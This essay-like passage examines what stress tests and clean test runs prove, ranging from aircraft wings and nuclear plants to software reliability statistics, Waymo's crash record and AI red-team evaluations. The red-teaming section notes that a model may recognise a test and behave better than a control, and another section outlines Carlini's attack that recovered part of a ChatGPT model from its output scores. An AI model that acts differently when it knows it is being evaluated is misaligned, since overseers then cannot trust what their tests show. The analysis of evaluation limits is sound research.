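In a February 2006 test, the Airbus A380's wing carried the limit load but ruptured between the two engines as the load rose from 145% to 150% of that limit, according to ATW's *Other News* (2006). It fell at most 3.3% short of the required 150%, which Airbus had expected it to reach with no margin. Alain Garcia, an Airbus executive, said in a Flight International report, reposted on an aviation forum, that the company had been saving weight and had "played the game" to achieve the ultimate load. Airbus later added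 about 30 kg of reinforcement, and regulators certified the aircraft that December.

The A380 wing failed its test, but the result was still strong evidence that the wing could carry the limit load. Another wing built to the same design would have to be about 31% weaker than the test wing to break at that load. For the 777, the figure is 35%. Both margins are larger than needed to cover the small differences between wings from the same factory. Reporting only that the 777 wing passed and the A380 wing failed would hide how similar the two results were.

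Breaking the wing also tests the engineers' calculations, which is one reason they don't stop at 150%. Most combinations of load are never tried on a real aircraft, so certification rests on "analysis supported by test", as a Boeing manager told Hoversten when the company was preparing the 787. To check its computer models for that aircraft, Boeing loaded a 50-foot section of wing in steps of 10% up to 130%, and then steadily until it failed, FlightGlobal reported. A model that predicts the breaking load to within a few per cent has passed the kind of risky test Popper admired, because a seriously wrong model would probably have missed.

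Airbus used the A380's break to recalibrate its model and then used the model to argue that production aircraft were strong enough. Airbus had fitted the recalibrated model to the break, so their agreement was no further evidence for the model. However, the correction was only a few per cent, because the original model had already come close to predicting the break.

Bending a new wing once until it broke was not a severe test for other kinds of fault. In 2012, inspectors found cracks in brackets inside the wings of A380s in service, which the bending test was unlikely to reveal. Airbus traced the cracks partly to the choice of alloy and to stresses from the way workers had assembled the wings.

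### What a higher load covers

Engineers learn a lot from a single overload test at 150% because they assume that a structure which survives one load will survive every lower one. The assumption is sound for a wing bent once in one direction, since less load means less stress in every part. It doesn't extend to loads from another direction or to thousands of repeated small loads. Repeated loads caused the metal fatigue that broke up Comet airliners in the 1950s, despite tests at much higher pressures than those in flight.

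The inference from surviving a severe test to surviving milder conditions can also fail outright. A turbine may run smoothly at full speed but shake itself apart if the operator holds it at a lower speed that matches one of its natural frequencies. A lift loaded to 150% of its rated weight should sound a buzzer and stay still, so the test never runs the motor. It would miss a motor that overheats at 95%, when the lift does move. Software often changes its behaviour under overload in this way. This is a separate problem from the sudden jumps that make any two inputs to a digital system hard to compare.

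A load slightly above the tested one can do much more damage, which the nuclear industry calls a cliff edge. At Fukushima in March 2011, the ground around the four worst-hit reactors was about 10 metres above the sea. A wave just below that height would have left the buildings dry. The actual wave, about 14 or 15 metres high, flooded the basements that housed most of the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment. The reactors lost nearly all their power within minutes, and three of them melted down.

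European governments responded with what they called stress tests of their nuclear plants. Operators worked out on paper what would happen as an earthquake or flood grew beyond what the plant was designed for, and as one safety system after another failed, however improbable that was. Regulators told them to look for cliff edges and gave two examples, water coming over the top of a dike and batteries running flat during a blackout. In its 2012 report on the results, the European Commission noted that at four reactors the operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all electrical power or the means of cooling.

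A plant that can withstand a six-metre flood can presumably withstand a five-metre one, so the inference from higher loads to lower ones still holds when there is a cliff edge. But a pass at six metres then gives no assurance about six and a half. A test to destruction would locate the edge, but here the operators had to rely on calculation, which could reveal only the weaknesses that somebody had thought to include.

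### Systems tuned to a known test

The 150% test remains good evidence of a wing's strength even if, as critics can object, the manufacturer knows the test in advance and builds whatever passes it. The rule is decades old, and Airbus designed the A380's wing to meet it with nothing to spare, but a wing can pass only by being strong enough to carry that load. Knowing the test helps the manufacturer mainly by showing where it can safely remove weight. The danger is that the wing may be too weak for loads that the test leaves out.

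Software can often pass a known test easily without having the quality the test was meant to measure. If programmers have the test inputs and keep correcting the program until it handles all of them, it will pass whether or not it has other faults. A faulty program would then have almost no chance of failing, so the test has almost no severity. Mayo compares such results to those of a Texan who fires at a barn and then paints targets around the bullet holes.

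She gives a real example from Duke University, where researchers built a model to predict which chemotherapy would help a patient. They were supposed to test it on patients whose data had not been used to build it. A student later revealed that they had dropped more than half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the two groups of patients separate, the predictions were no better than chance. Trials based on the model ran from 2007 to 2010, and more than 100 patients signed up for them.

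Selective reporting can also make a pass less severe, even if nobody changes the test. Suppose a test catches 90% of faulty controllers, and a manufacturer submits ten different faulty versions but shows the customer only one that passed. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The severity of the pass has fallen from 90% to 35%, although the certificate looks the same. A Bayesian who initially saw a 50% chance that the manufacturer can build only faulty versions, and who knew about the other nine, would lower that chance to about 39% after the pass, rather than to the 9% that would be right if only one version had been submitted.

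The objection therefore shows that many impressive passes did not come from severe tests. Mayo's definition already implies this, because it covers the whole procedure and not just the final run. Testers can restore some severity by keeping their inputs secret or by generating new ones for every attempt, as fuzzing does. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) notes that Mayo's account requires auditing the entire testing context, including the parts that nobody reported. A building manager who receives only a certificate can't do that, so she can't tell a 90% test from a 35% one.

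## The view that test results support a number, up to a limit

A building manager who wants more than a certificate can ask the lift's manufacturer how many tests the engineers ran, how they chose them and how many the lift failed. A statistician can use the answers to work out an upper limit on how often the lift will fail. That is less than Dijkstra wanted, but it is often sufficient for deciding whether people may ride. Halving the limit takes twice as many tests, so showing that a lift meets the strictest standards would take far more tests than is practical.

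### The rule of three

Suppose a lift has the same probability p of failing on every trip, and no trip affects another. It then gets through n trips without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the lift's failure probability were any higher, a clean run would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n, which they call the rule of three. After 300 clean trips, for example, they can say with the same confidence that p is below 1%. In Mayo's terms, that claim has passed a test with a severity of about 95%.

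The rule of three closely approximates the exact formula. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) used the exact formula to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, 0.5% or 0.2% takes 58.4, 597.6 or 1,496.3 trials without a failure, where the rule of three gives 60, 600 or 1,500. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, the 3 rises to 4.7 if the system fails once during the test and to 6.3 if it fails twice.

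For a system that runs continuously, T hours without failure support an upper limit of 3/T per hour on the failure rate. A lift that has run for a month without failure could still fail three times a month on average. To show that its doors open in motion less than once in ten years, the manufacturer would need to run one lift for thirty years, or thirty lifts for a year, without that failure.

All this assumes that the test trips resemble real ones, that nobody changes the program, and that the oracle detects every failure. If the oracle is known to detect only half the failures, the limit simply doubles to 6/n, but an unknown weakness is much harder to allow for.

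### A million years of testing

Some equipment in airliners must fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out what it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order by testing. Their example was a flight-control program whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10^−9.

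They started with a black box that receives K inputs an hour and has the same small probability p of failing on each. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or approximately 1 − e^(−Kpt). Even if the program is deterministic, its failures arrive at random, because nobody knows when the outside world will next supply an input that triggers a fault.

A failure probability of 10^−9 in ten hours means an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. If a laboratory runs several copies side by side, the average wait for the first failure is 10^10 hours divided by the number of copies:

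| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies. The table also understates the testing needed, since it gives only the time to see a single failure, and an estimate based on one failure would be very rough. By the rule of three, a failure-free run that supports the claim with 95% confidence would take three times as long, or about 3.4 million years on one copy.

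### Why repairs do not rescue the estimate

Engineers normally repair a program each time it fails, and the failures become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest repair. The model seems to let engineers use all the testing done during development.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six repairs. They plotted the logarithms of the six values and drew a straight line through them. On that line, each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, the flight-control requirement is a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^−15 per input, which the line reaches after 23 repairs.

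The last of the 23 repairs requires finding a fault that, on this line, appears only once in about 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, the average wait for that fault alone is 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that every repair works and that a line drawn through six points holds for another seventeen.

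Records of real debugging show the same diminishing returns. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, the expected time to the next failure was about 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, and the remaining faults are harder to find and less worth finding. In a large set of problem reports from IBM, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

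Littlewood considers another objection more serious for safety systems. The last repair may have introduced a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the earlier record would not reveal it. He concludes that the cautious course is to treat a repaired program as new and count only its failure-free operation since the repair.

### Systems that wait for a demand

Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that escapes their argument. If testing one input takes R hours, the average time to the first failure is about

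R × K × t / P

where P is the permitted failure probability for a mission of t hours. A system that receives few inputs in service (small K) and responds quickly (small R) can live through centuries of inputs in a short test. With a tenth of a second per test and the same requirement of 10^−9 in ten hours, they got these times:

| Inputs in service | Average test time to first failure |
|---|---|
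| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They did not expect the exception to help much. A flight-control program needs ten or more inputs a second. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, so R grows as K shrinks, and the oracle also needs time.

The exception matters for emergency systems, which sit idle until something goes wrong. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor may rarely face a real demand, but engineers can simulate thousands. According to Littlewood, about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure give 99% confidence that such a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 give the same confidence for once in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, after the station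 had received its licence.

Another way to try to get past the limit is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, but this depends on the versions failing independently. If they did, and each failed on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then measure the first rate and calculate the second. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Littlewood explains that some inputs are hard for everybody, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. Testers also can't measure the rate of joint failures directly in very reliable systems, because if such failures came once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show none.

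### A limit that moves

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli with a Bayesian argument. If an assessor considers every failure rate equally likely before testing, then after t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for a year without failure therefore has an even chance of doing so for another year, and a 99% chance would require 99 years without failure.

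They examined the other evidence engineers offer, including growth models, redundancy and good working practices, and found that each kind ran into limits as requirements became stricter. Combining the evidence helped, but often still fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. People could then deploy the system with limited confidence, accept a less strict requirement, or not deploy it.

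Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument after about 20 years and stood by it. Requirements had become stricter by then. Sizewell B's protection system as a whole had to fail at most once in ten million demands, while that of a planned successor, the UK EPR, was to fail at most once in a billion. Computers had also become much faster. By the rule of three, showing this for the EPR would take three billion demands without a failure, which a hundred simulators could run in about a year at one demand a second each. However, the oracle would have to judge billions of responses without missing the few that are wrong. Littlewood and Strigini say that such doubts about the test equipment now limit confidence more than the number of tests does.

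Littlewood and Strigini also corrected two ways others had used their work. They had shown only how much failure-free running each claim needs, and how much is feasible varies between systems. Some had nevertheless credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Others had argued that since nobody could demonstrate the aviation figure, regulators were right to certify aircraft software without trying to. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because if the evidence supports only limited confidence, the people accepting the risk ought to know.

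Many aircraft have since proved as safe as their makers promised. Littlewood accepts this, but points out that learning it from years of service is different from knowing it before the aircraft carried passengers.

### When a clean run becomes suspicious

To use Bayes' theorem, an assessor needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anybody can justify a prior in such detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what her evidence supports, for instance that she is 75% sure the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. She then uses the least favourable result from all the priors that fit this statement.

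Suppose she needs to know whether the system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. The least favourable prior puts 75% of the probability at exactly one failure in 100,000, and the remaining 25% just above one in 10,000, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean demands, her confidence is

0.75 × (1 − 10^−5)^n / [0.75 × (1 − 10^−5)^n + 0.25 × (1 − 10^−4)^n]

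which comes to 88% after 10,000 clean demands and 99% after 37,000.

This still assumes that the demands are independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt that assumption, using a model in which one failure may make the next more likely. In the extreme case, every test has the same outcome as the first, perhaps because the oracle is broken or all the tests are too easy. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands then has a 99.99% chance of passing the first test and therefore all the others, however many there are.

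The starting figures above come from an example in a second paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Adding an assumed 5% probability that the tests are linked in this way changes the assessor's confidence as follows:

| Clean demands | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
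| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 37,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The two columns stay close at first, but eventually further passes weaken the case for the system. A system that failed once in 100,000 demands on average would get through a million of them only about once in 22,000 attempts, while a broken oracle would report a million passes every time. Once the record is too good for the best system the assessor had thought possible, a fault in the test is the likelier explanation.

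Her confidence falls only because she ruled out a perfect system. If she had instead been 75% confident that the program had no faults at all, she would have expected a million passes, and her confidence would have risen towards about 94%. Further passes couldn't take it higher, because a perfect system and a broken test would both produce only passes.

Oddly, a few failures can help, because they show that the oracle can detect a failure and that the test outcomes don't depend completely on one another. Later successes then count for more. In Salako and Zhao's driving example, confidence eventually approaches certainty if there have been some failures but not if there have been none, though it takes far more miles. Planting a fault that the oracle should catch would remove some of the same doubt without waiting for the system to fail, but it wouldn't show whether the tests were too easy.

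The number of tests required can depend heavily on the choice of prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many demands a system must handle without failure to justify a 99% probability that it will handle the next 46 correctly. An assessor who considers every failure probability equally likely needs 4,602. If she specifies only how much probability lies in each of three ranges, in amounts consistent with that same prior, she needs 46,861. Her beliefs hardly differ in the two cases, but in the second she no longer relies on the exact shape of the prior.

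If a system fails once during the test and is then repaired, Littlewood's rule restarts the count, so the assessor with the uniform prior needs another 4,602 clean demands. An alternative rule, from a 1997 paper by Littlewood and David Wright, keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing. The total number of demands required then rises to 9,229. Since the failure came within the first 4,602, at least 4,627 always remain, so this rule is stricter, though it does assume that the repair did no harm.

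### What a fuzzer has not seen yet

The rule of three uses only the number of tests and failures. A fuzzer's log contains much more, because each input takes a route through the program and the tester can count how often each route came up. In *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme pointed out that ecologists have long worked with this kind of record. For example, a biologist who has trapped insects for a month wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species she has never seen.

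The standard estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking in the Second World War. If f₁ species have turned up exactly once among n insects, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about f₁/n. This is because f₁ of the n insects are the only ones of their species, so an insect picked at random from the collection has an f₁/n chance of belonging to a species not found among the rest. The next insect to arrive is in nearly the same position, except that it is compared with n insects instead of n − 1.

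Suppose a fuzzer sends a million random signals to the lift's controller without a crash, and 40 routes through the program have come up exactly once. The next signal then has about a 40 in a million chance of taking a new route. The rule of three puts its chance of causing a crash below 3 in a million, which is a tighter limit on crashes. The tester can still use the 40 in a million figure to see how much unfamiliar behaviour is turning up, and so judge whether another week of fuzzing is likely to be worthwhile.

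Neither figure estimates how often passengers will encounter a crash, because the fuzzer's signals don't follow the operational profile. The tester also needs a way to tell routes apart, which usually means adding code to the program to record them. If the controller is sealed, she has to use distinct outputs instead.

The estimate is harder to make for many modern fuzzers because they learn. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and makes variants of it, and becomes more likely to find a given fault as a result. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz showed that estimates designed for purely random inputs greatly understate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. A tester who trusted those estimates might stop orders of magnitude too early. The paper also proposes corrected estimates that account for the learning.

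### Deaths per mile

Driverless cars are a good test of these methods because the requirement is modest by aviation standards and the public record is large. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe. By the rule of three, the answer is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

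Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. RAND's *Driving to Safety* gives 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes this figure and similar estimates by Mobileye and Volvo for relying on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The approximation makes little difference at this distance. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the improved cars about 44, which is roughly the smallest difference that can be distinguished from chance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, was disappointed that the RAND paper cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the same kind of argument for aircraft more than two decades before.

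Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive such distances before putting cars on sale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has since driven them while carrying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. They drove 50 million of those miles in the previous three months, so they must have passed 275 million in early July.

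However, the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and Waymo's miles were not. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Nothing suggests that the Waymo caused either crash, but the national figure of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of who was at fault.

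At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. With two deaths, the 95% upper limit for Waymo is 6.3 divided by 271.3 million, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, which is twice the human rate. If we leave out both deaths because other drivers caused them, the limit falls to 1.1, almost the same as the human rate, but then the human figure should leave out such deaths too. Either way, the record can't yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

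Less severe crashes are common enough to support much stronger conclusions. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. Those figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. For crashes causing serious injury or death, Waymo calculates a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes compared with 58. Chance can hardly explain a gap that large. Even if the true figure were 7.8, the 95% upper limit for three observed crashes, Waymo's rate would be more than 85% below the human rate.

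The weak point is the figure for human drivers, which Waymo estimated itself. It used a correction of 32% to allow for injury crashes not reported to the police. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be more than 70%. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, the comparison leaves out motorways, covers cities with practically no snow and does not match the time of day. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million earlier miles. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, with 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo.

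A fall in injuries would imply a similar proportional fall in deaths if the same kinds of mistake led to both, in the same ratio as for human drivers. But a driverless car might be excellent at avoiding ordinary collisions and still have a rare fatal fault that a few hundred million miles of driving would be too few to reveal.

Software updates make it even harder to accumulate enough miles. Waymo's total goes back to 2019, and the software has changed since then. In May 2026, for example, the company paused its motorway service to fix how the cars dealt with construction sites. If Littlewood's rule for repaired programs applied, each update would set the count back to zero. Suppose a version stays in use for three months and covers 50 million miles without a death. The upper limit on its death rate would then be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. At that pace,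 the company would have to go about sixteen months without updating the software to reach 275 million miles.

Nobody would want that, since it would leave known faults in place. Adding up the miles of all versions is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the one before. But the total can't show that each version is, because a dangerous update last week would hardly affect an average over seven years. Salako and Zhao's model can't show it either, because it assumes that the failure probability is constant. The case for adding up the miles therefore depends on how carefully the company checks each update before release.

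### Red-teaming by numbers

Companies that test AI models often report that a set of dangerous requests produced no harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result is worth. She compares two possible models, a risky one that gives harmful answers at a certain rate and a safer one that does so half as often. The weight of a result is the factor by which it shifts the odds between them. For n clean answers, the shift towards the safer model is

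[(1 − safer rate) / (1 − risky rate)]^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For a test of that size, her formulas give these factors:

| Harm rate of the risky model | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 towards safer | 6.8 towards safer |
| 0.5% | 3.7 towards safer | 1.8 towards safer |
| 0.1% | 1.3 towards safer | 1.5 towards riskier |
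| 0.01% | 1.03 towards safer | 1.9 towards riskier |

When harm is rare, a single harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result, because both models would probably have produced a clean result anyway. Kaur correctly calculates that the clean result becomes the stronger evidence above a harm rate of about 0.13%, but this is easy to misread. At a rate of 1%, the risky model should produce about five harmful answers in 520 and the safer one two or three, so seeing only one is also a good sign. A single harmful answer counts against the model only at rates below about 0.27%, so the clean result outweighs a harmful answer that counts against the model only between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

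The number of clean answers a company needs grows in proportion as harm becomes rarer:

| Aim | 1% harm rate | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 5% chance that a model with this rate looks clean | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds tenfold towards the safer model | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

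The first row uses the rule of three again. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough for every aim in the 1% column and for none in the others. She concludes that no benchmark of feasible size is large enough for the rarest harms, but this depends on her assumption that 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run. An automated system could send more, but it would be harder to write a million prompts that are really different, since variants of one request tend to succeed or fail together. With ten prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, 520 prompts are equivalent to only about 274 independent ones.

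Skilled attackers can do far better than a fixed list, and Kaur extends the formula to them. The result depends on how often an attack campaign gets a harmful answer from a dangerous model and how often it gets one from an acceptable model, which is its false-alarm rate. If the rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards safety (0.9/0.1). A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the false-alarm rate is 85% instead, a failed campaign shifts the odds only by a factor of 1.5, and five failures in a row shift them less than one failure does when the rate is 10%. Companies usually publish only the attack success rate, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

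Kaur says the gap between the two rates matters most, which is roughly right, but her formula depends on the ratio of the two miss rates. A campaign that succeeds against 99% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones has a much smaller gap than one with rates of 90% and 10%, yet its failure shifts the odds fifteenfold (0.15/0.01) rather than ninefold (0.90/0.10). However, such a campaign would seldom clear an acceptable model.

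A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the answers to the earlier ones. To measure the detection rate, a company needs a positive control, here a model known to be dangerous. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks on them succeed. The rate measured on the control will be too high for the model under test if that model recognises the test and behaves better than the control did.

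Kaur assumed the 90%, 10% and 85% for illustration, and the harm rates in the tables are also assumptions. The true rates are largely unmeasured for the most serious harms, such as help with biological weapons. A company can therefore calculate how many prompts each column requires and still not know which column applies to its model.

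## The view that breaking a system teaches how it works

Some people think that breaking a system teaches more than watching it work, and they value stress tests mainly for what they teach about how it fails. A building manager can know a lift's maximum failure rate without knowing what would make it fail. An engineer who has found a repeatable way to make the controller fail knows at least one cause, and perhaps something about the design.

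### Ants, exploits and walkways

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, only a card to send to the company, which would then mail some. The friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address it was given. He thinks that engineers concentrate on making things work, whereas people with a security mindset think about "how things can be made to fail".

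Several readers commented that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly consider accidental failures, such as those caused by floods and lightning, while security people consider what somebody might do on purpose. For example, an engineer may check that a lift's card reader survives a power cut without considering who can buy a firefighters' key.

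Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking defences that others have built for AI models, goes further, writing in *Why I attack* (2024) that "the best way to learn how systems work is to try and break them". He reasons that a system's builders presumably don't know of a way to break it, so anyone who finds one must understand the system better than they do.

One of Carlini's own attacks recovered part of a ChatGPT model for a few hundred dollars. A language model chooses its next word by scoring tens of thousands of candidates. It calculates the scores by multiplying a much shorter list of h internal numbers by a fixed table of weights, so every set of scores is a mixture of the same h patterns. An attacker who collects more than h sets can calculate how many are independent of one another. This number is h, which the company may have kept secret. The attacker can also learn much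 about the table of weights from the same data. But Carlini already knew that language models end with this step, so the attack only filled in details of a design he understood in outline.

His argument also has counterexamples. Miller and colleagues crashed a quarter or more of the Unix programs they tested by sending them random characters, but they understood the crashes only after reading the source code. An attacker's understanding can be very narrow. Someone who reaches the top floor with a firefighters' key may not know how the controller decides which floor to visit next.

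The engineer Henry Petroski wrote about accidental failures in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985). He treated each new structure as a hypothesis that it will stand. If the structure stands, the designer's reasoning may still be wrong, because a generous safety margin can hide a mistake. A collapse forces engineers to look for the mistake.

One of his cases was a Kansas City hotel where two suspended walkways fell in 1981, killing 114 people. In the original design, both hung from the ceiling on the same long rods. The builders instead hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which was easier to assemble. The connections under the upper walkway had to carry the weight of both walkways, about twice as much as in the original design. An engineer could have worked this out from the drawings, but people checked only after the collapse.

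### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward gives a reason breaking things might teach so much. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that an explanation must show what would have happened if conditions had been different. Someone who understands why a lift stopped between floors can say whether it would also have stopped with a lighter load or on the way to another floor.

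On his account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention must change X without affecting Y by any other route. Suppose a lift slows down on hot afternoons, when it is also full. Watching it for a year may not reveal whether the heat or the weight is responsible, but loading it with sandbags on a cold morning will help show which. But if a tester cuts a sensor wire and accidentally shorts the power supply, she has changed two things and can't tell which stopped the lift.

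Breaking a system on purpose shows an engineer how it behaves under a condition that may never occur in normal use. But each break covers only one condition, and she still needs some way to use the cases she has tried to predict what would happen in others.

### Forty-eight propellers

Engineers can sometimes learn how a system behaves by testing it, without a theory of why it behaves that way. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti describes how William Durand and Everett Lesley tested aircraft propellers at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926. When the tests began, designers had no theory good enough for choosing a propeller to suit a new aeroplane.

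Durand and Lesley varied the shape systematically. In their first series, they gave the pitch, which is how far a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved like a screw, three values. They gave four other features, such as the width and outline of the blades, two values each. That made 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 models, each three feet across, which they ran in a wind tunnel at different speeds. For each one, they calculated the efficiency

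η = T × V / P

where T is the thrust, V the speed of the air and P the power that turns the propeller.

To apply the results to full-sized propellers, Durand and Lesley used the ratio V/(nD), where V is the speed of the air relative to the propeller, n is its turns per second, and D is its diameter. Propellers of the same shape have about the same efficiency when this ratio is the same. A three-foot model turning 30 times a second in a wind of 60 feet a second has a ratio of 0.67, as does a nine-foot propeller turning at the same rate on an aeroplane flying at 180 feet a second. The rule leaves out some effects of size and speed, so they later compared their models with propellers in flight.

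Designers could then use the measurements to choose a propeller, although nobody could fully explain them. Vincenti calls the method parameter variation and considers its independence from theory one of its great strengths.

Durand and Lesley didn't have to break their propellers to learn how they performed. If they had only spun each one until it flew apart, they would have learned its breaking speed but little about its efficiency. They could also estimate the performance of shapes between those they had tested, because a slightly wider blade usually performs only slightly differently. Software testers can't count on small changes having small effects.

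### Switching off parts of Netflix

The video service Netflix runs on thousands of servers, and its engineers change the software hundreds of times a day. Nobody has a complete specification of the system. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how the engineers learn about it by damaging it while customers are using it. Their early tool, Chaos Monkey, shut down servers at random. They later turned the practice into controlled experiments.

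An experiment starts with a measure of normal behaviour. Netflix uses the number of videos that customers start each second, which rises and falls predictably over the day. The engineers then predict that this number will stay normal despite a particular fault. For instance, one internal service stores where each viewer stopped watching. If this "bookmarks" service fails, films should start from the beginning, but people should still be able to watch them.

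To test the prediction, the engineers make the service fail for a small group of customers. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. A program at the entrance to the system picks 1% of users at random and marks their requests. When another program is about to call the bookmarks service for a marked request, it returns an error instead. Another 1% of users serve as a control group and get no fault. In the paper's example, the program that makes these calls normally runs on 180 servers, and each group gets two fresh servers running its own copy of that program. Both groups use the system at the same time, so the daily rise and fall in viewing affects them equally.

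The engineers also limit the damage. They run experiments only between nine and five on weekdays, when colleagues are at work to deal with trouble. Together, the experiments may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. A monitor receives counts of successful and failed starts every second and stops the experiment if too many customers have problems. Afterwards, a statistical program compares the two groups. If they differ, the engineers have probably found a weakness. Otherwise, the prediction has passed this test.

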